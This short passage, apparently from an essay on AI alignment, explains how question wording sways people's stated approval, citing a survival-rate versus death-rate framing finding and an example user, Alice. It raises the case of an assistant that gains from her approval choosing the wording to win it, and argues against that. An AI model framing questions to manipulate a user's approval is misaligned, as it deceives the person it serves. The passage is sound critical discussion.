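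Whether people say they approve can also depend on how the question is worded. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Alice might say yes if asked whether she is glad to worry less about food, but no if asked whether she is glad to have given up on her health. An assistant that gains from her approval shouldn't choose the wording.
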